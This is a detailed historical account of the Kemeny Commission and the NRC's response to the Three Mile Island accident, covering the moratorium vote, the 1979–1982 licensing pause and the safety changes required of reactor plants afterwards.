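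Acting on that warning required no new theory of reactor safety. It described the same fault, misreading and mistake that later occurred at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. Even Pigford, who disputed much else in the report, listed the failure to respond to earlier experience among the serious problems.

### The findings on the NRC

Congress had created the NRC partly to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission found the agency still "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. The NRC's five commissioners had delegated most of their judicial work to the appeal board and adjudicated only about a quarter of licensing decisions. They had also adopted stricter rules than necessary on private contact with the parties to a case, which further isolated them from the staff's reviews.

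The report found that the NRC gave priority in its reviews to parts labeled "safety-related". The utility proposed the labels and the NRC approved them, without precise criteria. The relief valve that stuck open at TMI-2 was not labeled safety-related because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve was not labeled because it had the relief valve in front of it. Neither valve therefore had to meet the NRC's design criteria, and inspectors ordinarily did not look at them.

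Inspectors relied heavily on paperwork. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for TMI-2 completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

The commission also thought the NRC had been too slow to impose new requirements on old plants. In 1975 the agency wrote a new plan for reviewing reactors but did not apply it to plants that already had construction permits. Under the new standards, more than one kind of signal could have triggered the sealing of the containment building, but at TMI-2 the building sealed only when the pressure inside passed 4 pounds per square inch, several hours into the accident. A senior NRC official thought the agency would probably have imposed the new sealing requirement on plants like TMI-2 if it had reviewed the standards one by one. The commission acknowledged that the late sealing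 had little effect on the small amount of radiation released, so the example illustrates how the NRC worked but does little to explain the harm.

The agency had shown the same reluctance over emergency planning. Hendrie had told a congressional committee that it had not imposed stricter planning requirements on running plants because it had to balance cost against safety, but the committee could find no significant cost.

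After the accident the NRC gave operators instructions that it soon reversed. On 5 April it told the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running if the emergency cooling started, but on 26 July it told them to shut the pumps down instead. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing "organization, staff, and attitudes", could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

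Pigford thought this went beyond the evidence. He argued that the members had not directly examined attitudes from before the accident, had no way to do so, and had hardly questioned companies unconnected with TMI-2. He also defended some of the NRC's practices. The commission had criticized the agency for requiring utilities to analyze accidents with only a single failure, when several things had gone wrong at TMI-2. Pigford explained that the rule's name was misleading, because a utility had to assume that a component failed, that the plant lost either its outside or its internal power, and that the most important active component then failed too. He agreed, though, that the analyses had paid too little attention to operators who might defeat the safety systems. Davis-Besse supports that narrower criticism, which doesn't depend on any judgment about attitudes.

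### What the commission recommended

The report contained 44 recommendations. Many were for the NRC, or whatever agency replaced it, but the commission also wanted changes from the industry, the states and the press.

| Addressee | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| President and Congress | Replace the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the NRC; create an oversight committee of up to 15 members; give the health secretary a right to comment on radiation rules |
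| NRC or its successor | Adopt safety improvements unless their cost clearly outweighed them; set deadlines for generic issues; review old plants against new requirements; demand better management from utilities; put new plants far from large populations |
| Utilities and suppliers | Set and police their own standards; train operators regularly, including on simulators; improve control rooms |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Lead planning for areas outside the plants; approve a state's emergency plan before a new plant there received an operating license |
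| States | Coordinate plans with utilities and local officials; improve plans around running plants by strict deadlines |
| News organizations | Employ reporters who understood reactors and radiation |

Several of the Kemeny Commission's *Commission Recommendations* concerned licensing. The commission wanted the NRC to settle safety questions before a utility had spent most of its money, and to hold one combined hearing when the plans were complete enough. It also proposed letting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards choose which applications to review and take part in hearings as a party.

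The Kemeny Commission wanted emergency planners to consider several kinds of accident and decide for each when people should stay indoors, take medication or leave. It rejected any single plan based on fixed distances. It also wanted regional supplies of potassium iodide, which keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine.

Recommendation A.8 was the most relevant to the licensing pause. The Commission recommended that, before issuing any new construction permit or operating license, the NRC consider which of the proposed safety improvements the plant needed, review the utility's competence and training, and make the license depend on approved state and local emergency plans. These reviews were case by case, with no set waiting period, but they applied to finished plants, and the NRC could hardly carry them out without delaying those plants for a while.

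### The halt that fell one vote short

The commissioners considered three proposals for a temporary halt to construction permits and adopted none. *Supplemental View by John G. Kemeny* (Kemeny, 1979) gives the text of the one they discussed at length. That proposal would have barred new permits until his commission, the NRC and Congress had finished their inquiries and the President and Congress had had an adequate opportunity to consider the results. Six members voted for it, four voted against, and two abstained. Adoption required seven votes, a majority of all twelve members, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

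A second proposal tied the halt to location. All twelve members agreed that new plants should be as far from large populations as feasible. Babbitt, Lewis, Marks, McPherson, Peterson and Taylor also wanted the NRC to issue no construction permits or limited work authorizations until it had adopted such guidelines. This proposal also received six votes. Kemeny, who had supported the first proposal, did not sign their statement. If all six of them had voted for the first proposal too, it would have passed with seven votes, so at least one of them must have declined to support it.

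Kemeny also voted for a stronger version of the first proposal, which got four votes. In all, eight members backed at least one version. Kemeny blamed the failure on disagreement over the criteria for a halt, and the vote counts support this. Pigford described the outcome as a final repudiation of the moratorium proposals by eight votes to four. He may have been counting the vote on the stronger version, in which case both accounts are accurate, but Pigford's omits how close the other votes were.

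Pigford opposed any halt, pointing out first that the containment had held in nearly all the radioactive material despite serious mistakes by the operators. He said the staff's analyses showed that it would have survived even a meltdown. Engineers found in the 1980s that fuel had melted, which partly supports this, but the fuel never broke through the reactor vessel, so the accident did not test whether the containment would have held if it had. Pigford added that the industry had already begun to reform itself, and that the members had not studied siting, the cost of new safety measures or how a delay would affect the country's energy supply. In his view, members who wanted a halt were relying on "their own personal extrapolations".

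Peterson saw the majority's caution as the same complacency the commission had criticized in the NRC and the industry. He wrote that a minority of members had "strongly resisted" anything that might delay construction, and that neither the commission nor its staff was free of the assumption that nuclear power was safe enough. He wished the inquiry had asked technically qualified critics of nuclear power to test its work. He also urged Congress and the President to enact both proposals that had fallen short.

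In *Supplemental View by Bruce Babbitt*, Babbitt was more troubled by the question of who should be allowed to run a reactor, which a halt would not have answered. The commission had found that Metropolitan Edison lacked the knowledge and staff to operate its plant adequately, and Babbitt saw many signs that others among the roughly 40 utilities running reactors were no better. Until then, he wrote, the NRC had assumed that any utility could have a reactor if it wanted one. Badly managed utilities also tended to survive because they were monopolies. Babbitt thought it might be safer to leave nuclear power to a few specialized companies, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg had proposed. He conceded that the commission had studied only one utility closely and had not had time to work out a specific rule.

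None of the three proposals would have affected operating licenses, so the seven nearly finished plants could still have started if a proposal had passed and the NRC had followed it. The vote had little practical effect on the pause because the NRC was already withholding permits voluntarily. It had a larger political effect, because a ban was harder to argue for in Congress after a presidential commission had investigated the accident for six months and not asked for one.

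### Carter's response

Carter replied on 7 December in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (Carter, 1979). He said he agreed fully with the Kemeny Commission's recommendations and was asking the responsible agencies to carry out "virtually all" of them. But he turned down the top one. He would keep the NRC's five commissioners and ask Congress to strengthen the role of chairman, who would run the agency from day to day, choose its key staff and act for it in an emergency.

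The argument for a single administrator was that one person would act faster and take responsibility for decisions. One member of the Kemeny Commission told Time that a group delays its decisions while it searches for "the lowest common denominator of agreement", and that a single director could not shift responsibility to others. According to the report, the NRC commissioners became absorbed in the details of evacuation planning and the wording of a press release during the accident, when they should have been deciding whether to seek an evacuation. Their inconclusive meeting on 30 May showed the same difficulty in reaching decisions. Strengthening the chairman's role addressed emergencies but not the slow decisions on policy and licensing, which still needed a majority of the five commissioners.

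Carter promised to appoint a new chairman from outside the NRC. In the meantime he gave the post to John Ahearne, a sitting commissioner, and Hendrie stayed on as an ordinary member. Carter put FEMA in charge of emergency planning outside the plants and gave it until June 1980 to review the plans of every state with a working reactor. He ordered faster progress toward stationing a federal inspector at every site, and he announced an independent advisory committee to report on what the NRC and the industry were doing.

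Carter also endorsed the licensing pause, but said the NRC should finish its work as soon as it could, no later than six months from that day, and then promptly resume licensing. He had earlier called nuclear power an energy source of last resort, but militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran a month before, and he was worried about imported oil. He said that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day, and that the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power or imposing a lengthy moratorium". The deadline was only a request, because the NRC was an independent agency and he could not order it to issue a license.

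### The NRC's answer

The NRC (1979) gave Congress a fuller answer in a letter from Hendrie on 21 December. A House subcommittee had asked him what would happen to the industry and the agency if the main recommendations became law. He replied that the NRC agreed with most of them, had already acted on many and could adopt nearly all without new legislation.

He listed some disagreements with the commission. He argued that letting the outside safety panel intervene in hearings would compromise its independence, although he welcomed the idea of excusing it from reviewing every application. The NRC had not decided whether to accredit training schools and preferred for the time being to tighten its own requirements for instructors and courses. The commission had also proposed that in an emergency the utility report on the plant's condition while a state agency handled public protection, but the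 NRC wanted all the officials to work from one press center so that they could give a single account if the facts allowed it.

Hendrie expected the changes to cost money and delay licenses, but not to impose "an unreasonable financial burden" on the industry. He thought safer plants and greater public confidence would more than make up for the expense. He gave this as his personal opinion and admitted that nobody could be certain of the effect until the agency worked out the details. Most of the requirements that utilities would have to pay for were not yet final.

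### The Rogovin report

The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry. It hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to direct a Special Inquiry Group, which reported in January 1980. Like the Kemeny Commission, the group found that the main problem was management, at both the NRC and the utility, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, which Carter had already decided against.

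The group estimated that if the crew had not blocked the leak when they did, a large part of the fuel would have started to melt within 30 to 60 minutes. Nobody yet knew that much of the fuel had melted anyway. The group warned that such an accident "could happen again" without basic changes in the industry and its regulation.

The agreement between the two inquiries strengthens the case against the NRC's organization, because one group answered to the President and the other to the agency under criticism. It gives weaker support for replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, because both groups studied one emergency that the commissioners handled badly, and neither could test how an administrator would have done.

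### Criticism from both sides

The industry was relieved by the report. According to Nader in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, one industry representative summed it up as "Proceed, but proceed with caution." Members of Congress from both parties praised it. Nader took this reception as a sign that the commission had avoided a clear answer. The commission had written that improvements would have limited effect if the same organizations carried them out with the same attitudes, so he thought it should have asked for a moratorium until the organizations had changed. He blamed Kemeny for not working harder to reconcile the members who wanted one. According to Nader, Kemeny answered that regulators would simply declare the conditions met and lift the moratorium.

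Nader also objected to the distinction between human and equipment problems. He argued that some machines are too demanding for people to operate reliably, and that questions about pipes and emergency cooling were still open. He noted that the commission had proposed restructuring the NRC but had not proposed public money for intervenors or protection for whistleblowers. This complaint is fair, because the NRC inspector behind the Davis-Besse warning had to bypass his own office to be heard.

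Pigford, by contrast, thought the commission had missed some of the NRC's worst faults. The agency had no numerical safety goal, so it could not judge when a plant was safe enough. It spent too much effort on issues with little effect on risk, and it imposed too many requirements without sound technical support or a comparison of costs and benefits. Few of its staff had practical experience designing or operating the equipment they regulated. His criticism was hard to reconcile with the commission's advice to presume in favor of safety improvements, because without a safety goal, that presumption gives an agency little reason to stop adding them.

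In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney, a more recent critic who supports nuclear power, describes both inquiries as factual and apparently honest but not fully independent, and thinks they were too lenient about accountability. He also objects that they treated an accident with no detectable radiation harm to the public as intolerable. The Kemeny Commission could still reasonably want to prevent another such accident, given the stress this one caused and what it revealed about the people in charge, but the commission never explained how much the country should pay to do so.

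### What became of the recommendations

The NRC acted most fully on the proposals it could adopt under its existing powers. The TMI Action Plan, the program of changes it published in 1980, covered operator training, control rooms and the study of operating experience. FEMA took over emergency planning outside the plants, and the two agencies agreed that both would review a state's plan before the NRC issued an operating license. The industry founded INPO, its own inspection body, in December 1979. Pigford had already cited the plans for it as proof that attitudes were changing.

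The changes at the top of the agency were more modest. Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 gave the chairman the executive and emergency powers that Carter had described and left policy, rules and licensing decisions to the five commissioners together. Carter never installed a chairman from outside, and Ahearne still held the post when Carter left office in January 1981. Babbitt chaired the new oversight committee, but it could only advise.

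Babbitt's question was only partly answered. The commission had asked for higher management standards, and Hendrie reported that the NRC had already acted on this. The hearings on restarting TMI-1 then examined one owner's management at length. But utilities kept running their own reactors, and nobody determined in advance which companies were fit to do so. The siting recommendation had even less effect, because it applied to new plants and utilities had almost stopped ordering them.

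## How licensing resumed, 1980 to 1982

Carter had asked the NRC to resume licensing by 7 June 1980, but at the start of that year its staff were still drafting the TMI Action Plan. They therefore picked out the items a plant would need before starting up, and on 5 January sent the commissioners a list of prerequisites for resuming licensing.

A woman in California was among those who had written to Carter in favor of a moratorium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) replied that it hoped to have approved requirements ready for all utilities shortly after 15 February. It acknowledged that late licenses for nearly finished plants would significantly affect the electricity supply, and promised to avoid unnecessary delays.

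### The near-term list and the first licenses

The commissioners approved the list on 7 February. They considered its items necessary for a new operating license but did not yet claim the items were sufficient. The list separated what a plant needed before loading fuel from what it needed before running at full power, so the NRC could resume licensing in stages. A reactor that has run at only a few percent of full power contains little radioactive material and gives off little heat after it shuts down. A utility could therefore load fuel, test its equipment and train its operators while the harder questions remained open. The NRC had made the same distinction during the 1976 halt.

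On 29 February 1980 the NRC issued its first license since the accident, which allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to load fuel at Sequoyah 1 and test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power. North Anna 2 and Salem 2 received similar licenses in April. The first full-power license went to North Anna 2 on 21 August and the next to Sequoyah 1 on 17 September. The agency had issued its first low-power license three months before Carter's deadline and its first full-power license about eleven weeks after it.

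Those were the only two full-power licenses issued in 1980, after none in 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. Before the accident, the agency had expected to issue 14 operating licenses in the two fiscal years through September 1980, although construction delays would probably have held up some of them anyway. It issued four full-power licenses in each of 1981 and 1982, the same number as in 1978.

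The seven plants that had been closest to a license in May 1979 had very different outcomes. Denton had expected Salem 2 to be delayed about three months, but its low-power license was delayed more than nine, and it did not receive permission to run at full power until May 1981. McGuire 1 received its full-power license in 1981, LaSalle 1 in 1982 and Diablo Canyon 1 only in 1984. Zimmer never received one, and its owners converted it to a coal plant. The accident was not the only cause of these outcomes. Zimmer had serious construction faults, and engineers found errors in Diablo Canyon's earthquake design.

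### From a necessary list to a sufficient one

The NRC published the Action Plan in May 1980 as NUREG-0660. The staff then reworked the February list to match the finished plan and issued it in June as NUREG-0694. It had four classes of requirement:

- work the utility had to complete before it could load fuel and test at low power;
- work the utility had to complete before it could go to higher power, up to full power;
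- steps the NRC itself had to take before it issued either kind of license;
- work the utility had to complete by a fixed date, which could fall after the plant had started.

The rest of the Action Plan would not hold up a license. The NRC would consider those items later through its normal procedures for new requirements.

The fixed dates were a compromise on the question that had divided the commissioners in May 1979. As Hendrie had wanted, a finished plant would not have to stand idle until every lesson from the accident was known. But its owner would have to make some changes after the reactor had begun operating, which Denton had hoped to avoid.

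In the autumn of 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff wrote more detailed instructions for the items that the commissioners had approved. They sent out a draft on 5 September and held four regional meetings about it in the week of 22 September. The final version, NUREG-0737, went to the owners of running plants, applicants for operating licenses and holders of construction permits. The accompanying letter, *Post-TMI Requirements*, made any item due before a plant's expected licensing date a condition of its license. Two identical plants could therefore face different conditions if one was finished later, because an owner whose construction slipped past a due date had another item to complete before loading fuel.

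### Who could argue about the list

The NRC intended to withhold a license from any plant that did not meet the requirements in NUREG-0694. But it had not adopted them as regulations, a step that would have required publishing a proposal and considering public comments. Licensing boards ordinarily judged a plant against the regulations and would not hear an argument that a plant in full compliance was still unsafe. The commissioners therefore had to tell the boards how to treat requirements that went further than the regulations.

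They did so in a policy statement on 16 June 1980. They concluded that the list was "necessary and sufficient" as a response to the accident, and that boards should judge applications against the existing regulations as supplemented by the list. An applicant could argue that an added requirement was unnecessary, and an intervenor could argue that the plant did not comply with one, but nobody could argue before a board that the added requirements were too weak or that the accident called for others. For example, an intervenor could not argue that a plant needed a certain instrument before it started rather than a year afterwards.

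Ahearne, Hendrie and Kennedy voted for the statement, while Gilinsky and Bradford dissented. A year earlier, Bradford had worried that boards might exclude evidence they would later need. That concern now applied to every contested plant, because the statement excluded testimony about whether the list was adequate.

Lawyers for intervenors attacked the draft before the final vote. Jordan (1980), writing to the commissioners on 13 June for the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, argued that the NRC could lawfully add to its requirements only by adopting a regulation after public comment, or by proving in a hearing that the existing regulations were inadequate and establishing what should replace them. In either case the public could argue for something stronger. The draft used neither method but still treated the Action Plan's requirements as nearly equal to regulations. He wrote that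 the special protection regulations had in hearings depended on the public having had a chance to comment on them first.

Jordan's client had recently won a case on a similar point, *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979). The NRC had relied on a policy statement for its assumption that spent fuel would leave the Vermont Yankee site before the plant's license expired. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the question back for the agency to resolve in a hearing or a rulemaking. Jordan also objected that the draft would let the industry argue that requirements were unnecessary but would not let intervenors argue that they were inadequate. He saw "no legal distinction between those two interests" that could justify the difference.

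Ahearne (1980) answered on 30 June that Jordan had misunderstood the statement. Intervenors kept all their existing rights, including the right to use new information from the accident to show that a plant violated an existing regulation. They had also gained the right to argue about whether a plant complied with requirements that went beyond the regulations, so the change allowed "more issues, not fewer". The majority thought the remaining limit was reasonable after so many investigations of the accident. Ahearne added that a policy statement did not have the force of law. The commissioners themselves had to act before any operating license could be issued, and if a party then challenged the statement's validity in a particular case, they would have to answer the challenge on its merits.

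Ahearne was right that intervenors could argue about more than before, but his reply did not answer Jordan's charge of unfairness. Jordan had compared intervenors' rights with those of applicants, while Ahearne compared them with the rights intervenors had previously had. The offer to consider challenges at the end was also more limited than it appeared, because Ahearne promised an answer "based on the state of the record". A party that had been unable to present evidence to a board about the list's adequacy would have had trouble getting that evidence into the record.

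The majority did have a practical argument that if every board could reconsider the whole list, different boards could reach different answers. The same argument favored treating generic issues apart from individual licenses. A rulemaking would also have prevented inconsistent answers, while giving both sides a hearing, but it would have taken longer than the six months Carter allowed.

### The December revision

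Kennedy's term ended on 30 June, two weeks after the vote. That left four commissioners, two of whom had been in the majority of three. On 18 December 1980 the NRC issued a revised policy statement, which replaced NUREG-0694 with NUREG-0737 and removed the imbalance that Jordan had complained of.

| Argument before a licensing board | June 1980 | December 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant violates an existing regulation | Allowed | Allowed |
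| The plant does not meet an added requirement | Allowed | Allowed |
| An added requirement is unnecessary | Allowed | Allowed |
| The added requirements are insufficient | Barred | Allowed |

Kennedy's departure may help explain the change, since the two commissioners who had dissented in June could now block anything the other two wanted. The legal risk Jordan had described was another good reason for the change, because a court that accepted his argument could have overturned licenses already granted.

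Under the revision, a party that had missed the deadline for raising an issue still needed a good reason for being late, and a party that wanted a board to reopen a closed hearing still had to meet the usual strict standard. The commissioners also asked anyone who disputed the requirements to explain how their point related to the accident and why it mattered. Intervenors at nearly finished plants, where the hearings were well advanced, therefore gained less from the change than those at plants with years of construction left. The June restriction had been in force for six months, during which the NRC issued its first two full-power licenses since the accident.

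The staff soon proposed a way to keep this argument out of licensing hearings again. Dircks (1981), the agency's executive director, asked the commissioners in *Proposed Rule Related to TMI-2 Requirements for Operating License Applications* to publish for comment a rule containing the same requirements as NUREG-0737. Intervenors would have had a chance to comment, as Jordan had asked. But parties could not ordinarily challenge regulations in a licensing hearing, so intervenors would have been able to argue that the requirements were too weak only once, in the national rulemaking, instead of at each plant.

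### Construction permits

Reviews of construction permit applications had been suspended since the accident, and the NRC did not return to them until it had settled the requirements for finished plants. The commissioners considered the matter on 1 August 1980, in a meeting transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Near Term Requirements for Construction Permits for Power Reactors* (1980). Six cases were pending, including an application for a manufacturing license, which would let a company build reactors of a standard design in a factory before it had sites for them.

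Robert Purple, who presented the staff's proposal, set out four options. The NRC could go back to the requirements in force before the accident. He called this unacceptable and mentioned it only as a lower limit. It could apply the same requirements as for nearly finished plants, which was probably the quickest way to get new capacity but would miss the chance to make larger improvements before anyone had poured concrete. It could also wait until it had written its major new rules on siting and severe accidents. The applicants would then know exactly what they had to build, but would lose at least two years and perhaps three.

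The staff preferred the remaining option, which was to apply the requirements for nearly finished plants and add special conditions on a few subjects where new rules were still to come. Applicants would have to leave room in their designs for what those rules might require. The drawback, Purple acknowledged, was that applicants would start building without knowing what the rules would be.

Accidents that badly damage the core were the hardest of these subjects. The NRC was considering three kinds of equipment for them: filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment building, systems to control hydrogen, and a structure under the reactor to hold molten fuel. Denton thought a designer could leave room for the first two but was less sure about the third, because nobody really knew what it would look like. Even so, an applicant could take useful steps early, such as choosing concrete that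 would give off less gas if molten fuel reached it. The staff proposed to ask for this kind of assurance "to the extent practicable" and to let each applicant argue that a particular feature would not fit its plant.

This was less than the NRC might have asked of an entirely new plant. The commissioners were working out conditions for six pending cases, in which the reviews were mostly complete, the designs were largely finished, and many of the hearings had closed. Denton said that a new application would give the agency a cleaner slate and that risk assessment might then play a much larger part. Ahearne asked when he expected the next one. Denton said utility executives had told him that the plants already before the NRC were probably all it would have to deal with until about 1990, and he called even that date "a very hazy picture".

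The staff's option was meant to spare the applicants a full wait of two or three years, but it took more than eighteen months to put into effect. Purple expected an interim rule on severe accidents by about October 1980, but the NRC did not issue the final version until December 1981. In July 1981, Eisenhut, the director of the NRC's Division of Licensing, sent the applicants a proposed rule and a revised list of requirements, NUREG-0718. The commissioners had not yet adopted the rule but had authorized the staff to review applications against it. In *Licensing Requirements for Pending Construction Permit and Manufacturing License Applications* (1981), Eisenhut told the applicants that if they met the proposal and the existing regulations, the staff could conclude that a permit would not endanger public health and safety. This gave them a definite standard after more than two years, though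 the commissioners could still change it.

The final rule, 10 CFR 50.34(f), took effect on 16 February 1982. It applied only to the six applications pending on that date, which it listed by name. Five were for construction permits, covering ten reactors: Allens Creek in Texas, Black Fox in Oklahoma, Pebble Springs in Oregon, Perkins in North Carolina and Skagit/Hanford in Washington. The sixth was from Offshore Power Systems, which wanted to build reactors on floating platforms. Pilgrim 2 was no longer pending because its owner had canceled it in 1981.

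None of the five applicants for construction permits received one. The owners canceled eight of the ten reactors in 1982 and the other two in 1983. The only license the rule produced was a manufacturing license, issued in December 1982 to Offshore Power Systems, which had no customers and built nothing. The rule had offered utilities a way to resume just as the last of them were giving up. Denton had heard of no new orders as early as August 1980, so the requirements themselves were probably not the main obstacle, though eighteen more months of uncertainty could only have made a doubtful project harder to defend.

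### How long the pause lasted

The length of the pause depends on the license. The table counts from the day of the accident because the freeze did not formally begin until much later.

| License | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power license | 28 March 1979 | 29 February 1980, Sequoyah 1 | 11 months |
| Full-power operating license | 28 March 1979 | 21 August 1980, North Anna 2 | Almost 17 months |
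| Construction permit, until the new rule took effect | 28 March 1979 | 16 February 1982 | Almost 35 months |
| Construction permit, until the NRC next approved a new power reactor | 28 March 1979 | February 2012, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia | Almost 33 years |

By its own count, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued two construction permits for power reactors in 1979 and no more until at least September 2024. Those two must date from before the accident, since the agency suspended its reviews in March. The Vogtle reactors did not get separate construction permits in 2012 because they received combined licenses, which cover both construction and operation.

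Sources disagree about the length of the pause mostly because they count to different licenses. Writers who say it lasted less than a year are usually counting to Sequoyah's low-power license, and those who say a year and a half are counting to North Anna 2's full-power license. Walker and Wellock give both dates and say which kind of license each refers to. Sources also start counting from different dates. The commissioners did not vote for the freeze until 4 October 1979, less than five months before they licensed Sequoyah. Counting from one full-power license to the next gives almost two years, because the last one before the accident went to Arkansas Nuclear One 2 in September 1978, but almost seven months of that gap came before the accident.

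The 33-year figure is accurate but misleading as a measure of the pause. The NRC withheld construction permits for about the first three years. After the last applicants withdrew in 1983, it had no applications pending.

For finished plants, 17 months is the best single figure, but it measures how long the agency took to resume licensing, not how much time any one owner lost. North Anna 2 was first, and Salem 2 waited nine months longer.

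## What plants had to change after the accident

The licensing pause kept new reactors from starting, but about 70 others were already running, and their crews could misread a gauge or overlook a closed valve, as the crew at Three Mile Island had. The NRC therefore applied most of its new requirements to both running and unfinished plants. Owners of running plants got a deadline for each requirement and could usually do the work while the reactor was shut down for refueling.

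### From the first bulletins to a single list

The NRC's inspection office sent the first instructions in April 1979 as bulletins, which describe a problem and require owners to report what they have done about it. The NRC asked owners to study a detailed chronology of the accident. Owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors also had to review similar events at other plants, including the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

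In May, Denton's office set up the "lessons learned" task force, and new licenses would have to wait for its report. Its 22 members were mostly engineers from across the agency. In July they published the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), usually called NUREG-0578, which set out 23 requirements in 12 areas.

The members voted on each proposal separately, and a proposal needed the support of two-thirds of those present. They looked for measures that would provide "substantial, additional protection", the test in the 1970 backfitting rule. They relied on engineering evaluation and their own judgment of how much each measure mattered for safety. The test they described did not include cost. They left out any measure that the other inquiries seemed likely to contradict.

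Except for operator licensing and emergency planning outside the plants, the task force thought its list and the bulletins would together be enough to keep operating plants safe and to license those nearly ready. It warned that more items might follow. Plant owners were already carrying out the first set when the NRC published its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*, which dealt with broader questions. The Kemeny Commission and the other inquiries then added more recommendations, and the NRC combined them all in the TMI Action Plan.

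| Stage | Date | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0578 | July 1979 | 23 requirements |
| NRC letter to owners | Autumn 1979 | 20 licensing requirements and 3 matters for new rules |
| Draft Action Plan, as the industry counted it | February 1980 | About 51 further steps for owners |
| Action Plan tracking list | November 1980 | At least 129, including the NRC's own tasks |

The NRC's *TMI Action Plan Tracking System (APTS)* (1980) lists 54 items on operational safety, 58 on siting and design, and 17 on practices and procedures, as well as a group on emergency preparedness and radiation. On 24 November 1980, 13 items were complete and 34 were inactive. Many of the items were studies or policy decisions for the NRC, so any one plant had to make far fewer changes than there are items on the list.

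Plant owners worked from NUREG-0737, which collected the accident-related items that the commissioners had approved by 30 October 1980 (Eisenhut, *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*).

Even a requirement that nobody seriously disputed could take years to put in place. In July 1979 the task force recommended that every plant install monitors able to measure very high radiation inside the containment building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to owners about the monitors in September and October, included them in the Action Plan in 1980, and set out the details in NUREG-0737. The NRC's final instructions gave owners of running plants until 1 July 1981 to have their designs ready for review and until 1 January 1982 to have the monitors working, almost two and a half years after the recommendation.

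### How advice became an obligation

A NUREG is a staff report and has no legal force of its own. The NRC turned the task force's recommendations into requirements by letter and gave owners about 16 months to meet them, in two stages. Owners wrote back with commitments. From 1981 the agency issued orders confirming many of these, which made missing those deadlines a violation of an order.

New plants were simpler, because the NRC could write an unfinished item into the license as a condition. It could also amend a plant's technical specifications, the part of its license that limits how it may run. The radiation monitors required such an amendment. An owner who wanted to do something different had to explain and justify it in detail by 1 July 1981. The utility bore the burden of proof, as it did for new licenses during the pause.

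Three of the 23 items, including two on hydrogen, went beyond existing regulations and needed new rules. The task force wanted the NRC to put all three rules into effect immediately, without first publishing a proposal for comment. The NRC did not issue its final rule on the hydrogen items until December 1981.

The third proposal was the most severe in the report. An owner who found that a plant was running, or had been running, with an entire safety function lost, such as emergency feedwater, would have to begin shutting down and have the reactor cold within 24 hours. The company's senior officer for the plant would then have to explain the cause and the planned correction to NRC officials at a public meeting, and the reactor could not return to power until the NRC approved.

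The closed feedwater valves at TMI-2 had prompted the idea of a shutdown rule. The task force noted that errors that serious were rare among the many mistakes plants reported each year, but they kept happening. It considered having the NRC inspect each plant's maintenance and operating procedures in detail instead, but thought this would take enormous resources and many years. The shutdown rule would have made a serious error so expensive and embarrassing that utilities would find their own ways to prevent one.

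The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that utilities had to become more reliable but doubted that compulsory shutdown was the best way to achieve this. It told Hendrie on 13 August that a rule short of shutdown might work as well, such as requiring the owner to show why the NRC should not act against the plant. A compulsory shutdown might also have given plant staff a reason to hide mistakes. The NRC never adopted the rule in the form the task force proposed.

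### The failures behind the changes

Most of the requirements matched something that had gone wrong at TMI-2.

| What went wrong at TMI-2 | What plants had to do |
|---|---|
| A control-room light showed the signal to the relief valve, not the valve's position | Install a direct indicator of valve position, or a gauge for flow through the valve |
| Operators did not realize that water in the core was boiling away | Install a subcooling meter and train crews to recognize poor core cooling |
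| Closed valves blocked backup feedwater for eight minutes | Start backup feedwater automatically and show its flow to each steam generator |
| Hydrogen collected in the reactor vessel | Install vents that operators could open from the control room |
| Hydrogen burned inside the containment building | Improve hydrogen removal, and fill some containment buildings with nitrogen |
| Coolant samples were dangerously radioactive | Provide a safe way to take and analyze samples on site |
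| The control room made the accident hard to diagnose | Review the room's whole design and add a display of the main safety readings |
| Nobody on the shift had engineering training | Keep a shift technical advisor on duty |
| Operators had not practiced for an accident of this kind | Train on simulators that could reproduce more kinds of accident |
| The NRC had no inspector based at the plant | Resident inspectors, whom the NRC itself had to supply |

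A subcooling meter shows how far the coolant is below its boiling point at the current pressure. When the margin reaches zero, steam is forming and the core may soon be uncovered. The crew at TMI-2 had temperature and pressure readings but did not combine them. The meter does this automatically, and it was much easier to add than a gauge for the water level in the vessel. Owners first had to make better use of their existing instruments, then tell the NRC what else could show the water level more directly.

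The feedwater requirement matched the accident less closely. The backup pumps at TMI-2 had started automatically, so requiring automatic starting would not have prevented the eight-minute delay. The flow gauges addressed that delay more directly, because they would have shown the crew that no water was reaching the steam generators. Automatic starting helped at other plants, where operators had to start the pumps by hand. The task force recommended both changes for Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering reactors because the NRC had already dealt with Babcock & Wilcox reactors through bulletins and orders.

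Some items had an even looser connection to the accident. TMI-2 never lost outside power, but the task force wanted emergency power for some of the heaters that control pressure in the pressurizer. In some designs, a power failure would disable those heaters and force the crew to control pressure with the emergency cooling system. The accident had shown that plants used that system more often than designers had assumed, and the task force wanted to reduce its use. The task force also asked for full-scale tests of relief and safety valves by July 1981, including tests with mixtures of steam and water.

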